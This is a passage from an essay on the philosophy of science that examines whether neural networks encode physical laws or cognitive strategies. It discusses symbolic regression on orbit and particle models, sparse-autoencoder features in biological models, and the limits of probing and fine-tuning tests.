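Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, answers that their claim is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the claim means that people can always write down a true account. Hempel required laws to be general, but Páez regards a list of weights as a set of particular facts about one artefact. Páez also thinks that talk of causes and mechanisms inside a network is only an analogy, because the network is a piece of mathematics. He argues that nobody can verify which weights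 produced an output, since many different settings would have fitted the training data equally well.

This last argument is weak, because anyone who has the file can read the weights this network uses, even if the data don't determine them. The argument about laws is better, because the weights hold for a single program, much as Hempel's generalization about bald men held for a single school board. But Páez is not entirely consistent on this point, and writes elsewhere in the chapter that a model covers infinitely many inputs and is therefore "akin to a law of nature".

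Both sides of this dispute are discussing why the network gives its output, so a scientist who wants to learn about the world doesn't have to settle it. Páez explicitly sets aside whether the features behind a prediction have any causal connection in the world. A radiologist with the full trace would know why the network answered "dense" but would still need to find out what made the tissue dense.

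### Formulas from messages

A network is easier to learn from if its designers give it parts that could correspond to parts of the world. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) did this for simulated particles that push and pull on one another. They knew the force law in each simulation, such as a spring force or a pull that weakens with distance, and trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration without giving it the law.

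The network has two learned parts, a pair function and a motion function. The pair function takes two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The program adds up the messages that reach a particle, and the motion function turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian physics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle from other particles add up to a net force, which determines its acceleration.

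This design does not require the messages to be forces. The researchers tried to write the messages' most variable components as combinations of the true forces. When each message contained 100 numbers, these combinations accounted for at most 3.6% of the components' variation. When the researchers limited each message to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, two or three, the combinations accounted for at least 94.7%.

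A short argument shows why this limit matters. Leave mass aside, call the motion function g, and suppose the network is right for any number of particles. If a single neighbour sends the message e₁, then g(e₁) must equal that neighbour's force, f₁. If two neighbours send e₁ and e₂, then

g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂).

A continuous function with this property can only stretch, rotate or mix the components of a message. If a message has as many components as a force, we can undo this, so the messages must be the forces, apart from some stretching and rotating. If a message has 100 components, many different messages lead to the same force, and the extra components can hold almost anything.

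The researchers then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, on the messages. The search program assembles formulas at random from symbols and operations, changes and recombines the most successful ones, and keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. It recommends the formula at which a little extra complexity reduces the error most. In a two-dimensional simulation with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance, the best formula with a complexity of 14 had an error of 2.48. At 16 the error fell to 0.47, and at 18 it was still 0.42. The formula at 16 was

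message = (4.59·m₂Δy − 15.5·m₂Δx)/r²,

where m₂ is the other particle's mass and Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis. Dividing Δx or Δy by r gives only a direction, so the second r in the denominator makes the strength proportional to m₂/r. That is the simulated law, once the receiving particle's own mass cancels. The numbers 4.59 and −15.5 come from the stretching and rotating.

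Cranmer and colleagues tried this on eight simulations. They recovered the correct law in all eight with the short messages and in none with the 100-number messages. When they kept 100 numbers but penalized large values, they recovered it in six. Yet the networks with long messages often predicted about as well as those with short ones, so we could not have told from the predictions which network would yield a law. In the two-dimensional spring simulation, for example, the error was 0.047 with long messages and 0.046 with short ones.

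The network was still necessary. When the researchers ran the formula search directly on the positions of six particles, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly. Searching for two unknown functions at once means testing them in pairs, so if each function has a billion candidates, there are 10¹⁸ pairs. Once a network has separated the two functions, the program only needs to search two lists of a billion.

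### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to real orbits in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

The researchers built a good deal of physics into the network. For each pair of bodies, it calculated a force that depended only on their relative positions, and it applied an equal and opposite force to the other body, as Newton's third law requires. It added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. Under Newton's second law, that number served as the body's mass. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would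 treat all directions in space alike, and expressed distances on a logarithmic scale. Their formula search favoured simple expressions and used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

They did not tell the network how the force depends on distance or mass, how strong gravity is, or how heavy any body is apart from the Sun, whose mass they set to 1. The search tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

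F = −G·M₁M₂·**r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies. Dividing it by r³ leaves a force that falls off as the square of the distance. The search also recovered the gravitational constant, G, quite accurately. The masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after the researchers put the formula into the program and fitted the masses again. Most of the poor estimates were for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only way to weigh a planet is to see how it moves something else.

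This law includes the central mass, which Kepler's rule leaves out. Lemos and colleagues had data on moons as well as planets, so the central mass varied. Io's orbit around Jupiter is about 1.1 times as wide as the Moon's orbit around the Earth, but Io takes 1.8 days to complete it instead of 27.3, because Jupiter is about 318 times as massive as the Earth. The extracted law accounts for this difference, so it also works for planets of other stars.

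The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses did as well over the three test years as Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula is much easier to use and understand. The network needs more than seven million multiplications to predict the next half hour, and reading through them would not show a scientist the inverse-square relation.

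Beisbart's description of this work as "explanation in, explanation out" is only partly fair. Lemos and colleagues took the ideas of force and mass from Newton, and they say they could not have succeeded without such assumptions, but they did not build in the inverse-square form. Cranmer and colleagues used a similar design to recover spring and 1/r forces from data that followed those laws. The design does rule out some laws, such as one in which the pull between two bodies depends on the position of a third. It is a separate question whether a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns such a force law when it trains on orbits without these assumptions.

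Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer, using a simulation of how dark matter clumps together under gravity. Their network predicted the density of matter around each clump from the masses, positions and speeds of neighbouring clumps. The formula they extracted from it had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand. They then repeated the exercise, leaving the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. On those clumps the network's error was 0.142, more than twice its training error, while the formula's was 0.089, slightly higher than in training.

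The result is impressive, but the formula is closer to Balmer's than to Newton's law. It has seven fitted constants, including an exponent of about 20 on the distance between clumps. Doubling the distance multiplies that term by more than a million, so in practice the formula adds up the matter within a certain distance and leaves out the rest. The researchers could see why nearby mass should matter, but found other parts of the formula less clear and left them for later work.

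### Strategies from very small networks

Psychologists often don't know what the parts of a network should stand for, so they can't build in the right structure. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead made the whole network small enough to interpret. In one of their data sets, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point these probabilities swap without warning. The network receives the monkey's last choice and its outcome, updates its units, and predicts the next choice.

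A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, far more than the 2 to 10 parameters of the usual psychological models. But only one or two quantities inside it change from trial to trial, so the researchers can draw everything it does on a graph. With one unit, they plot the monkey's current preference between options A and B along the bottom, measured as

L = log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B).

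L is 0 when the monkey is indifferent and 1.39 when it would choose A 80% of the time. The height of the graph shows how much L changes after each combination of choice and outcome.

Existing theories predict different graphs. In standard reinforcement learning, the monkey keeps a running value for each of the options, A and B, and a series of failures with A makes it indifferent between them. A monkey that reasoned perfectly would treat each failure of A as evidence for B and come to prefer B. The curves from the one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices looked much more like reinforcement learning, but they also showed that the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference. None of the more than 30 standard models the researchers tried had allowed for this.

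A two-unit network also differed from the usual models. When an option failed, its value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Suppose A is worth 0.8 to the monkey, B is worth 0.4, and each failure closes half the gap. After two failures of A, the usual rule reduces its value to 0.2, so the monkey now prefers B. If A's value drifts towards B's instead, it falls only to 0.5, and the monkey still slightly prefers A.

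Li and colleagues tested the new rule by adding it to a standard reinforcement-learning model. The modified model predicted better than models with the usual drift towards zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. They also fitted networks to simulated animals whose strategies they knew, and the networks predicted about as well as the true strategies did. This makes it less likely that the patterns found in the networks were spurious.

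The rule has some claim to be explanatory on Woodward's account. The experimenters decided at random whether each choice earned a reward, so we can treat the reward as an intervention and use the rule to work out how the monkey would have behaved if the outcome had been different. We have less reason to trust the values of A and B, because nobody measured them in the monkey's brain and very different processes can produce the same records, as the example of the two accident-prone factories showed. Craver would still ask what in the brain produces the drift.

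It is also unclear how far the method extends. A small network needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one animal before it beat the standard models, but experiments typically collect only 150 to 200 from each person. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one to imitate it for each individual. The networks that fitted people best had between 5 and 20 units, too many to draw on a graph. The researchers summarized them with linear approximations, which can miss curves like those they saw in the monkey.

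### Features in models of proteins and genomes

The largest scientific networks have thousands of units in each layer, and a single unit rarely stands for anything in particular. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. One reason may be that a network represents more features than it has units, so it stores each feature as a pattern of activity across many units.

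A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. In the notation of *PairSAE* (2026), it takes a list of activities, x, and computes

h = σ(E·x + b) and x̂ = D·h + c.

Here h is a much longer list of features, σ is a function that keeps them from being negative, and x̂ is an approximation of the original activities x, rebuilt from those features. The columns of D are the patterns. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the entries in h at zero.

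Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could represent this as 3 of the pattern (1, 0) plus 4 of the pattern (0, 1). If it also has the pattern (0.6, 0.8), it could instead use 5 of that pattern alone. Both representations are exact, but a common form of training penalizes the sum of the amounts used, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so it favors the representation with a single active feature.

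*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein model with six billion parameters. The autoencoder turns 2,560 activations into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. The language model GPT-5 described every feature, assigning 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to enzyme catalysis.

Such labels are hypotheses. According to *ProtSAE* (2025), researchers usually name features after training by comparing them with databases of existing biological knowledge. This is a good way to find familiar biology, but the databases have no entry for a feature that represents something new, so Boge's worry about discoveries that nobody has a concept for applies here too.

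A feature's label may hold only partly on other data, as happened with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the model's features correlate with exons and introns, the parts of a gene that cells respectively keep and cut out when they make a protein. The makers of Evo 2 also found a feature associated with prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active just where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. As a detector it scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

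The feature tracks prophages in genomes that weren't used to find it, but "prophage" is only a rough description of what it responds to. Even a perfect prophage feature would show where the viruses are, and biologists would still have to find out how they got there.

Researchers can also switch a feature off and see what changes inside the network. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, did this with Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. When Kendiukhov switched off features chosen for their biological labels, 50.9% to 68.5% of the resulting causal links connected features that share a term in biological databases. For features chosen at random, the figure was 21.5% to 26.3%. That is still at least 2.5 times what chance would produce, but anyone who looked only at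 the labelled features would have greatly overestimated how closely the networks follow known biology. Kendiukhov stresses that these links are causes inside the model, which may differ from causes inside the cell.

### From the network to the world

Freiesleben and colleagues set out when scientists may make that step from the model to the world. In a traditional scientific model, they say, every element represents something. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. Fitting a straight line gives

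expected maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

In a linear model that predicts students' maths grades from their Portuguese grades, the intercept is the expected maths grade of a student with an average grade in Portuguese. The slope, 0.77, is the expected difference in maths for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network that also uses other recorded facts, such as age and parents' education, reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. But its weights have no such meanings, and Freiesleben and colleagues call looking for a meaning in each one "a hopeless enterprise".

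The force networks are an exception because their designers made the messages meaningful. For ordinary networks, Freiesleben and colleagues propose interpreting the whole function instead. They start from a question about the world and ask whether a perfect predictor could answer it. In their example, a network predicts students' maths grades. With squared error as the loss, a perfect predictor would give the average maths grade of all students who share the same recorded facts. A researcher can therefore estimate the expected maths grade of students with 15 in Portuguese by averaging the network's predictions for real students with that Portuguese grade. The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. The result is reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but not outside that range, where there are few students. The uncertainty estimate assumes that the training method would be right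 on average over many data sets, which nobody can test.

They distinguish this from auditing a model, which aims to find out how the model behaves. An auditor may feed it any input, but a scientist should use only inputs that could occur. For example, the model of crop yields in the valley predicts yield by adding rainfall and river level, which are always equal there, although the true yield is twice the rainfall. An auditor who lowers the river level in the input and leaves the rainfall alone will correctly conclude that the model relies on the river, but would be wrong to conclude that the crops do. A scientist who wants the expected yield when the rainfall is 3 can average the predictions for real records with that rainfall. The average is 6, which is correct because the river level in those records is also 3.

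These averaged predictions only show associations, so the researcher can't tell from them whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths. To answer that with the network, they could set every student's Portuguese grade to 15, leave the other facts unchanged, and average the predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues accept the result as a causal effect if the network predicts as well as possible and the other facts on record are the right ones to hold fixed. Roughly, these facts must include whatever influences both grades, such as help from parents, and exclude anything the Portuguese grade affects. The researcher needs knowledge from outside the network to judge whether they do.

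Lemos and colleagues were in an unusually good position to draw causal conclusions. Hardly anything affects the acceleration of a planet or large moon except the positions and masses of the other bodies, and their data covered nearly all the bodies that matter. Biologists who find a link between two genes in Geneformer know much less about what else affects both, so they need to test the link in living cells, as Hu and colleagues call for.

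## Whether an accurate predictor has the law inside it

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that they had designed around forces between pairs of bodies. Most networks have no such design. A general-purpose transformer trained only to predict where planets will be next might still learn a force law, since a force law produced its data, or it might learn something closer to Kepler's ellipses. Since 2025, several teams have looked for physical laws inside networks that predict physical systems. Their findings conflict, partly because they tested different things.

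### Asking an orbit predictor for forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. The score is so high partly because most of the planets barely move between observations. Judging by the errors the team reports, guessing that every planet stays put would score about 0.998. But the network was also accurate a hundred steps ahead, where its squared error was about a thousandth of that of the stay-put guess.

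The team then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a new task, which was to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network's predictions already relied on Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force is a simple function of the masses and the distance. The team started with the eight planets of the solar system and supplied the force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions at the other points were poor.

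For a larger test they used 10,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on the network's forces. The search could use the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r, and should have found m₁m₂/r². The team repeated it on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)).

The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the right-hand side is therefore always about 0.54, and the formula gives every planet the same force at every distance.

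All five formulas describe the output of one fine-tuned network, which computes one function, so Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Because the search returned five different formulas for the same function, it probably didn't find a good short one. When the forces were right, the search returned Newton's law all five times. Those forces came from a reference model the team built, which had the true positions, velocities and masses and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases.

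The reference model had an advantage, though. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which could not be worked out from these trajectories because a planet's mass cancels out of its orbit and the simulated planets did not pull on one another. The team partly made up for this by supplying two force values from each test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions around their common centre reveal the masses. This time the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. That force weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Between 10 and 20 astronomical units it falls by a factor of about 22,000, while Newton's falls by a factor of 4.

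A failure on this test does not prove that a network lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other 440 were poor. Any of the three could have written out Newton's law on request, so they had the law in one sense but did not apply it.

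### Testing what a network learns next

The force test is one case of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network on many small, artificial data sets and examine how it fills in the missing outputs, rather than reading its internal activity as an ordinary probe does. Each set leaves many outputs open, so the ones the network produces reveal its inductive bias. If the network has learned how a system works, its outputs should depend only on the system's true state.

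The simplest example is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A network learns to predict the next call. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" lead to the same state, the second pad. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and have it label others. They do this 100 times with new random labels.

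The results are summarized by two measures, R-IB and D-IB, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R-IB is high if sequences that end on the same pad get the same label. D-IB is high if sequences that end on different pads do not consistently get the same label. Both are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label does perfectly on R-IB and fails D-IB. Networks scored well with two pads and worse as the number of pads grew. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its most probable next call was always legal.

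For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the team adapted the same idea. They made up 100 quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a planet's Newtonian state, and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples of each. The network often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same state, and it gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues also tested a network on the board game Othello. It learned from lists of moves and never received the board, but its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. They suggest that the network keeps only as much of the board as it needs to find the legal moves. In support, they found that it was worse at telling two boards apart when both allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different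 ones (0.63). When they fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, its board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one.

The Othello scores have a serious problem, however, because they don't reflect the clear benefit of learning the game. An untrained transformer, which started the labelling task from random parameters, scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the one that had learned the game. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

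Vafa and colleagues report that the scores predict success on such tasks. They combine the two measures in a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and correlate it with accuracy on three tasks across five types of network, trained and untrained. They give the correlations without signs, but recalculating them from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. One untrained network with a ratio of about 23, far above all the others, accounts for much of the negative correlation. The first measure alone is associated with better accuracy. The combined score is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the rules of a system, and the direct test with forces is better evidence.

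### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the format of the network's data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's internal code for its bin had an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate an inverse-square force. They admit that the network might have such a map in a form that a linear prediction misses.

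They therefore trained transformers on ordinary coordinates. The network used its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so at first small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. It then predicted better than networks that used bins.

The last change limited how many past positions the network received. To find out what the networks encoded, the team used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activities, fitted to match a chosen quantity as closely as possible. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, the values were about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues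 call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

The two-position network had a good deal of help. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law of motion says approximately that

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms give the planet's next position if nothing pulled on it. A network that receives exactly two positions and predicts the third accurately must therefore supply the acceleration, which for a planet of unit mass is the force. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1 around a star with GM = 1, observed every 0.2 time units as in this experiment. Its horizontal coordinate goes from 0.980 to 1 and back to 0.980. The formula gives an acceleration of −0.04/0.04, or about −1, which is correct. Anyone who has the two inputs and the prediction can recover the components of the force by simple arithmetic,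 so it is unsurprising that a linear probe can too. This does not explain the probe's success with the overall strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of the components.

The researchers limited the network to two positions, which built in the assumption that the future depends only on where a planet is and how fast it is moving. They did not build in the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the network had to learn that from the data. Lemos and colleagues gave their network more help than this. The assumption suits many physical systems, but somebody has to know that it suits the system at hand.

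The limit also works only because every orbit in the data has the same GM. If the star in the example were twice as heavy, the same two positions would lead to a horizontal coordinate of about 0.940 instead of 0.980, but the network would give the same output for both stars because its inputs would be identical. Like Kepler's laws, the two-position network encodes the pull of one particular star and leaves out the mass.

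The longer view gave better predictions, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. At the noise level that worked best in training, each coordinate is typically off by 0.1. The planet in the example moves only 0.2 between observations, so two noisy positions give a very poor estimate of its speed. A network with 100 positions can average out most of the noise by fitting one ellipse to all of them.

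The ellipse-fitting network is also correct within its data, because Newton's law makes a single planet move around a fixed star in an ellipse. Shmueli's point about prediction and explanation applies here, except that neither model is false. Someone who chose between the two networks by their errors would pick the one that describes orbits, and would need another reason to prefer the one that computes the force. Liu and colleagues offer one, speculating that a network with the mechanism would do better in situations unlike any in its training data. *MultiEcho*, a 2026 study of networks that predict video, similarly treats geometric regularities alone as not enough evidence that a physical law has emerged.

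### Reading the network without retraining it

A third team, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that Vafa's network contained more physics than the force test revealed, because fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. Fine-tuning can change every parameter in the network. If it overwrites the part that tracks distance, the network will then predict forces poorly, whatever it contained before.

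They kept the network's parameters fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. On 50 sets of orbits generated under conditions outside the network's training range, the probe's forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 for forces from the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had partly converted positions into forces. The probe's accuracy also counts against the idea that the coarse map of coordinates had made forces impossible to recover.

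The team then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers had hardly changed, but activity in the later layers no longer resembled the original. Speed and distance from the star had become harder to read from the later layers, while mass had not. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

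Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that none of the networks had learned to predict the explosion well, and linear probes on the best one had an average error of 140% in estimating the gas's energy. Fine-tuning that network to predict energy reduced the average error to 18%, but the network had learned about energy from the fine-tuning examples.

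The orbit comparison was slightly uneven, though. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, whereas the linear probe seems to have learned from 10,000 examples across the network's original range. The team blames the narrow data for some of the damage, and it may well explain the poor force predictions for the solar system, which has only one star. But it can't explain the rest of what Vafa's team found, because their larger test used stars of half to five times the Sun's mass and still produced no sensible law.

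The claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is weaker than the correlation suggests. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's forces, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term containing a sine. The part they identify as the law omits the product of the two masses, which Newton's law requires. In the simplest formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance, from 0.46 at one astronomical unit to 0.79 at ten. The probe also did badly on two of the real planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and an error of about 70% in the strength of the force for Uranus. Forces can be estimated fairly well from the information in the network, but that information falls short of a law.

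Both teams can be right about the network. Vafa's team asked how it would behave as it learned something new, and found that it would not build on Newtonian forces. The other team found usable information about forces in the original parameters. This doesn't contradict the first finding, but it does rule out the stronger reading that the network had no such information. The first finding should worry a scientist who wants to adapt an orbit predictor to a new problem, while the second should encourage one who wants to extract a formula from it.

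### Decodable and used

A linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's activity, but not that the network uses the quantity to make its predictions. To show that it does, researchers have to change the quantity inside the network and find that the output changes accordingly.

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, by Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, examines transformers that predict the motion of a weight on a spring, with or without friction. A physicist can calculate the weight's next position and speed by multiplying the current ones by a small table of numbers, called the matrix exponential, which depends on the spring, the friction and the time step. The researchers could read these numbers from the transformer's activity. When they altered the numbers, the transformer's predictions shifted as the formula implies, so it had learned this standard method and was using it.

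Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, report the opposite for the energy of a pendulum. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed from its current ones. In suitable units, with angle θ and speed ω, the energy is

H = ½ω² − g cos θ,

and without friction it stays the same throughout the swing. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00.

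The probe's weights define a direction in the space of the network's activities. To test whether the network uses the pendulum's energy, Liao and Cao take one state of the pendulum, replace the activity along that direction with the activity from another state, the donor, and let the network finish its calculation with all other activity unchanged. Suppose a layer has two units with activities of 3 and 1, and the energy direction is (0.6, 0.8). The energy reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the donor's reading is 4.6, they add 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes the activities 4.2 and 2.6 and the reading 4.6.

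Liao and Cao did this for many pairs of states and calculated the correlation between the difference in energy and the change in the output. They call this the transfer correlation. It should be near 1 if the output follows the donor's energy, and near 0 if the output does not depend on it. For the network's prediction of the next state, it was −0.01. They then trained a small additional network, called a head, to calculate the pendulum's largest angle from the same activities. This angle depends only on the pendulum's energy. For the head's output, the transfer correlation was +0.97. They conclude that whether a network uses a decodable quantity depends on what its training rewards.

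An obvious objection to the second number is that we should expect the head's output to change when somebody changes the energy reading, because energy is easy to read in the activities the head receives, and the head learned to calculate something that depends on energy. If the head were a plain weighted sum that outputs the energy, its weights would be much the same as the probe's, and the transfer correlation would be close to 1 by arithmetic alone.

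Liao and Cao reply that the activities, the probe and the replacement are identical in both cases, so the difference cannot come from what the activities contain. That is true, but the difference comes from the head, which is not part of the original network. The +0.97 is still a useful check on the method, because if it had also been near zero, the replacement might not have worked. The check is uncertain, though, because a more cautious estimate by the same team gave only +0.17 for the pendulum.

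They also reply that a tautology could not predict anything. In another experiment, they trained 12 networks on a task that offered a misleading shortcut, and could decode the right quantity from all 12 with an R² of 1.00. The gap between the two transfer correlations correlated at 0.97 with accuracy once the shortcut stopped working. This is better evidence that the measure picks up something real. But the networks fell into two groups, six that failed and six that succeeded, so the experiment shows that the measure can separate two very different kinds of network, but not that it can rank similar ones.

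The result for the next state, −0.01, matters more for the question of what the network does, and it has a different weakness. At a given angle, a pendulum with more energy moves faster, but it may be moving to the right or to the left. Suppose a network did use energy to work out the next speed. Raising the energy would then push the next speed up when the pendulum swings to the right and down when it swings to the left. Over equal numbers of both, the two effects would cancel and the correlation would be near zero. Liao and Cao found that the correlation is always near zero when a quantity has no straight-line relation to the outputs across the data, which is what one would expect if the measure misses effects of this kind. It would be safer to measure how far the output moves in either direction. (They also list a transfer correlation of −1.02 for another system, which no correlation can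 be.)

There are other reasons to think they are right about energy. Over a short step, the next angle is θ + ωΔt and the next speed is ω − g sin θ·Δt, and neither formula contains the energy. In one network that Liao and Cao trained to predict waves, a probe could barely recover the energy (R² = 0.13).

But a physicist who calculates the pendulum's motion with those two formulas does not use its energy either, and the physicist clearly has the law. Energy conservation follows from the law of motion, so a network could apply the law at every step without using the energy. The experiment supports the general warning about linear probes, but it gives little evidence about whether the pendulum network has the law of motion.

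### What it takes to show that a network has a law

Accurate forecasts are evidence only that a network describes its data well. The forecasts may not even respect the law's consequences. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports on a network that predicts a pendulum's motion accurately, but whose predicted swings have energy that fluctuates 36,000 times as much as the energy of the true ones. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because the true fluctuation is only the rounding error of a simulation. The network's energies varied by 0.023, while the energies of the pendulums in the data ranged from about −10 to 4.5. The network therefore conserves energy approximately, as one would expect of a good fit.

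Fine-tuning tests are evidence of what a network will do with a new task. If Vafa's network had given correct forces after a handful of examples, that would have been strong evidence that it already had something like the law, because so few examples would not have been enough to learn the law from scratch. Its failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have contained the information and fine-tuning may have failed to use it or erased it.

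A linear probe on an unchanged network supports the claim that the information is present and easy to read. This means less when the quantity is easy to calculate without the network. The jump from 0.45 on the raw coordinates to 0.91 inside the network is therefore more informative than the near-perfect force reading in the two-position network. Only changing a quantity inside the network can show that the network uses it.

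Even a network that uses the right quantity may use it correctly only for some inputs. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) tested for this with a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a person walking. By the Doppler law, the shift in the frequency of the returning signal is f = 2v/λ, where v is the person's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. The training data included neither f nor v. The researchers altered the recordings to increase, decrease or reverse v, and checked whether the average predicted frequency changed in proportion. The transformer hardly responded to sideways motion, as the law requires. Over the range of speeds that the radar can measure, it scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement with the law. Outside that range, it no longer followed the law closely.

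They also found which parts of the transformer were responsible by copying the activity of selected parts from a run on the altered recording into a run on the original one. Copying nine of the 18 parts recovered 91% of the agreement with the law. Some of the nine were attention heads, which compare different moments in the recording. A linear probe could not read the person's speed well from any single one of these heads, but it could from all of them together, with an R² of 0.76. Someone who had probed them one at a time might have concluded that the transformer has no representation of speed.

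Chen and colleagues stress that they studied one simple law in one small network and tested only the average frequency of the signal. None of the three orbit studies goes as far. Liu and colleagues could go further with their two-position network, because the formula for the next position gives the exact effect of changing the encoded force. If they raised that force by 1 unit in some direction, the predicted position should move by 0.04 in that direction. To show that the network has Newton's law, and not only the pull of one star, they would also have to train it on stars of different masses, and the network would then need at least three positions.

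## Whether the network holds under intervention and outside its data

Changing a quantity inside a network shows how the network reaches its output. Testing whether its function meets Woodward's standard for an explanation requires changing the system it models and checking whether the function still gives the right answer. A network can fail this test because the inputs lie outside the range of its training data, as with a storm stronger than any on record. It can also fail on an ordinary input produced in an unusual way, such as a low barometer reading that someone got by pushing the needle.

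### Pearl's charge of curve fitting

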